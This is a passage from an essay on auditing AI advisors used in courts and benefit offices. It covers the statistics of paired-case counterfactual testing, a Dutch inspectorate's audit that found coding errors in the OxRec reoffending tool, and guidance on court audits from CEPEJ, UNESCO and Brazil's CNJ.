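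A language model often writes both the recommendation and the explanation. The explanation is prose rather than a rule, so the auditor first has to work out what it implies the model would recommend if the facts were different.

### What 300 clean pairs prove

Suppose the auditor changes the claimant's religion in 300 independent pairs and the advisor never changes its answer. The true rate of wrongful changes could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no change in n pairs is

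(1 − p)ⁿ

An advisor with a 1% error rate would get through an audit of 300 pairs without a failure about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). By the rule of three, after n pairs without a failure, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. For 300 pairs that limit is about 1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. In an office that decides 40,000 similar claims a year, a 1% error rate would affect 400 people. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 pairs without a failure.

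The limit applies only to claims like the ones tested, so the auditor should draw test claims at random from the office's files where she can. Reporting results for each legal element requires more pairs. If she spreads 300 should-change pairs evenly over the six conditions, each condition gets 50, and even if the advisor fails none of them, its error rate on that condition could still be as high as about 6%.

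It would be cheaper to take 30 files and edit each one ten times, but those 300 pairs would not be independent. If the advisor refuses a claim because of the claimant's savings, it will probably go on refusing whichever of ten religions the auditor enters. With m edits per file, the number of independent pairs that n pairs are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results from the same file are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 pairs give as much information as about 55 independent pairs, and the upper limit rises to 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 30, and the limit is about 10%. When no pair fails, the auditor cannot estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count files instead of edits.

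A language model may also change its answer when the file stays the same, so the auditor should run identical files twice before she tests any edits. Suppose the second answer differs for 15 of 300 files, or 5%, and changing the religion gives a different answer for 24 of 300, or 8%. Only the difference of three percentage points is evidence that religion affects the answer, and that evidence is weak. If we treat the two figures as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 7 points. With 3,000 files and the same percentages, it would run from about 2 to 4.

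This subtraction can miss a real effect if the advisor's answers are very unstable. Suppose the advisor refuses a claim in half its runs, so two runs disagree half the time, and that changing the religion raises refusals to nine runs in ten. A run on the original claim and a run on the edited one still disagree half the time, so the subtraction gives zero. For such claims, the auditor has to compare the proportions of refusals instead.

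Computing costs need not be an obstacle. Chen and colleagues' LexGuard costs about eight cents and takes 107 seconds per case. At those rates, running both versions of 300 pairs ten times each would cost about $490 and take 179 hours, or less if several runs happened at once. Paying lawyers to label the pairs will probably cost much more.

### When the lawyers disagree

At least two lawyers should label each pair independently and give their reasons. Some disagreements will come from badly written edits, which the auditor can fix. Others will be about the law, such as whether "spouse" includes a partner of thirty years. If the auditor settled those by majority vote, they would be grading the advisor as if an open legal question had one right answer.

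The auditor can leave disputed pairs out of the error rate, as long as she reports how many there were. If her lawyers disagreed as often as the *PROSE* reviewers, about 12% of the time, she would leave out 36 of 300 pairs. If those were the hardest pairs, the advisor's score on the rest would make it look more accurate than it is.

The disputed pairs can still show whether the advisor is consistent. If it never counts the partner as a spouse, however a clerk words the claim, the office needs to know that buying the software meant taking one side of an unsettled legal question.

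### What queries can show

Much of this audit requires only the ability to enter cases and read the answers. Other questions require more access.

| What the auditor can use | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| The advisor itself, with any case she enters | Whether a chosen change alters the output, and whether a stated counterfactual is true |
| Stored inputs and outputs | What the advisor did in a past case, and how its advice differs between groups |
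| Training data | Whether past decisions were biased, and whether test cases were already in the data |
| Code, version history and model weights | Programming errors nobody thought to test for, when they began, and how the model represents a fact internally |

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a court can answer the legal question in a discrimination case from queries to the system. If changing only an applicant's race changes the outcome, the court need not know whether the training data or the algorithm caused the change, though the company would need to know that to repair the system.

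An auditor can't reconstruct a past decision by querying the system unless somebody kept the input. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor can usually explain a diagnosis later, whereas an AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless its designers plan for it. They recommend keeping the data from each decision so that an investigator can test the decision afterwards.

Detecting entries that stand in for a protected characteristic, such as age, also requires data about that characteristic. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would therefore let designers collect protected characteristics, but only to check the system, because an official who had the forbidden information might combine it with the advisor's recommendation. Lawsuits are harder to prepare for, because the relevant factor may become clear only after the decision.

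The auditor must also make sure she is testing the version that handles real claims. If the supplier gives her a separate copy, she can run some stored claims through it and compare the results with the original outputs.

### The Dutch audit of OxRec

The Dutch inspectorate Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid had fuller access than this in a public audit it carried out between January and October 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, examines OxRec and three other risk tools that the Dutch probation service uses when advising prosecutors and courts. OxRec estimates the risk of reoffending from 13 characteristics, and the service uses it more than 43,500 times a year.

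The inspectors read the source code and found three errors that had been there since 2018. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the score for general reoffending. It also classed people imprisoned for less than six months as non-prisoners, but because the formulas were swapped, these people got the right one by accident.

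The service had also left out two characteristics without retraining the model. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. For migration background, it gave everyone 30.75% of the original weight, because that share of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had such a background.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs through the intended version and the Dutch one.

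| Risk category in the Dutch version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These percentages count every combination equally, including any that no defendant has ever had, so the proportion of real defendants in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

The inspectors kept the case the same and changed the program, so this was not a paired-case test. Their method reveals where the software departs from the intended formula, but not whether the formula uses facts it shouldn't. The Dutch human rights institute considers two of OxRec's inputs, neighbourhood score and income, likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Staff cannot enter a defendant's migration background, so a paired-case test could not vary it, but it could vary the neighbourhood score to show how much that input matters.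 The inspectors instead cited the probation service's own estimate, an average effect of 0 to 2%, although their 2.9 million combinations already included every pair that differed only in neighbourhood score.

Anyone able to enter cases could also have found the swapped formulas without the code, by comparing the software's answers with OxRec's public formula. But the inspectors needed the service's own records, including the version history, to establish that the errors dated from 2018.

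The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security later said that OxRec was on pause, in consultation with the prosecutors, courts and prison service, and would return once all the improvements were in place. It also told parliament that the probation service was investigating possible discriminatory elements.

The inspectors consider OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The probation service disagreed that it was AI, because it does not keep learning. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the dispute to examine the boundary between classical statistics and AI. If the inspectors are right, OxRec must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030, later than new systems because it was already in use. The requirements the inspectors list include risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Paired-case tests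 are not among them, though such tests could provide evidence of accuracy and robustness, and the logs could preserve the inputs an auditor needs.

### When a person makes the final decision

In 2023 and 2024, probation staff reached the same assessment as OxRec in 78% of cases. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid could not establish whether staff would have judged differently without OxRec, and did not examine how it affected the service's advice or court rulings. Staff may have followed the score, or both assessments may have reflected the same criminal record. There was reason to suspect that the score influenced staff, because the software showed it immediately before asking for their final assessment and a training podcast told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.

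An audit of the advisor therefore can't show how it affects rulings. That requires a test in which the advice changes. A judge can't decide the same file twice without remembering it, so the auditor could give one closed file to many judges and vary the advice at random. Suppose 35 of 50 judges detain the defendant when the advice is "high risk", and 20 of another 50 detain when it is "low risk". The high-risk advice raises the detention rate by 30 percentage points compared with the low-risk advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 49. The auditor would need to repeat the test with other files, since advice may matter more in close cases.

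The auditor should use closed files because deliberately wrong advice could harm a real defendant. In live cases, a court could instead withhold the advice at random and compare rulings made with and without it. Comparing judges who choose to use the advisor with those who don't would be less informative, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

### What guidance for courts requires

Recent guidance for courts calls for audits but gives little detail on how to run them. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) comes closest to recommending paired cases. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) include "counterfactual/A-B testing" among the safeguards against discrimination, but give no method or sample size. They don't mention testing whether the advice changes when a material fact does. CEPEJ also recommends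 independent technical audits and wants courts to have the right to verify algorithms and training data.

In December 2025, UNESCO released guidelines on the use of AI in courts (CADE, *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*). According to Odisha Plus (2025), they call for outside experts to be able to examine a system's code, training data and outputs. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier draft called for developers to agree to cooperate with outside audits commissioned by the court organisation.

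A draft resolution from Brazil's National Council of Justice, CNJ (2025), proposes more limited access. It ties the depth of an audit to the system's impact and does not require unrestricted access to source code if there is effective oversight of data use and automated decisions. Paired-case tests would suit this approach because auditors can run them by querying the system, without seeing its source code.

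CEPEJ also says that judges should not have to justify departing from an AI system's output, whereas Dutch probation staff must give reasons when they depart from OxRec. Exempting judges protects their independence, but it leaves an auditor with fewer written reasons that might point to errors in the advice. A court could let judges report suspected errors voluntarily, and the auditor could turn each report into a new pair of cases.
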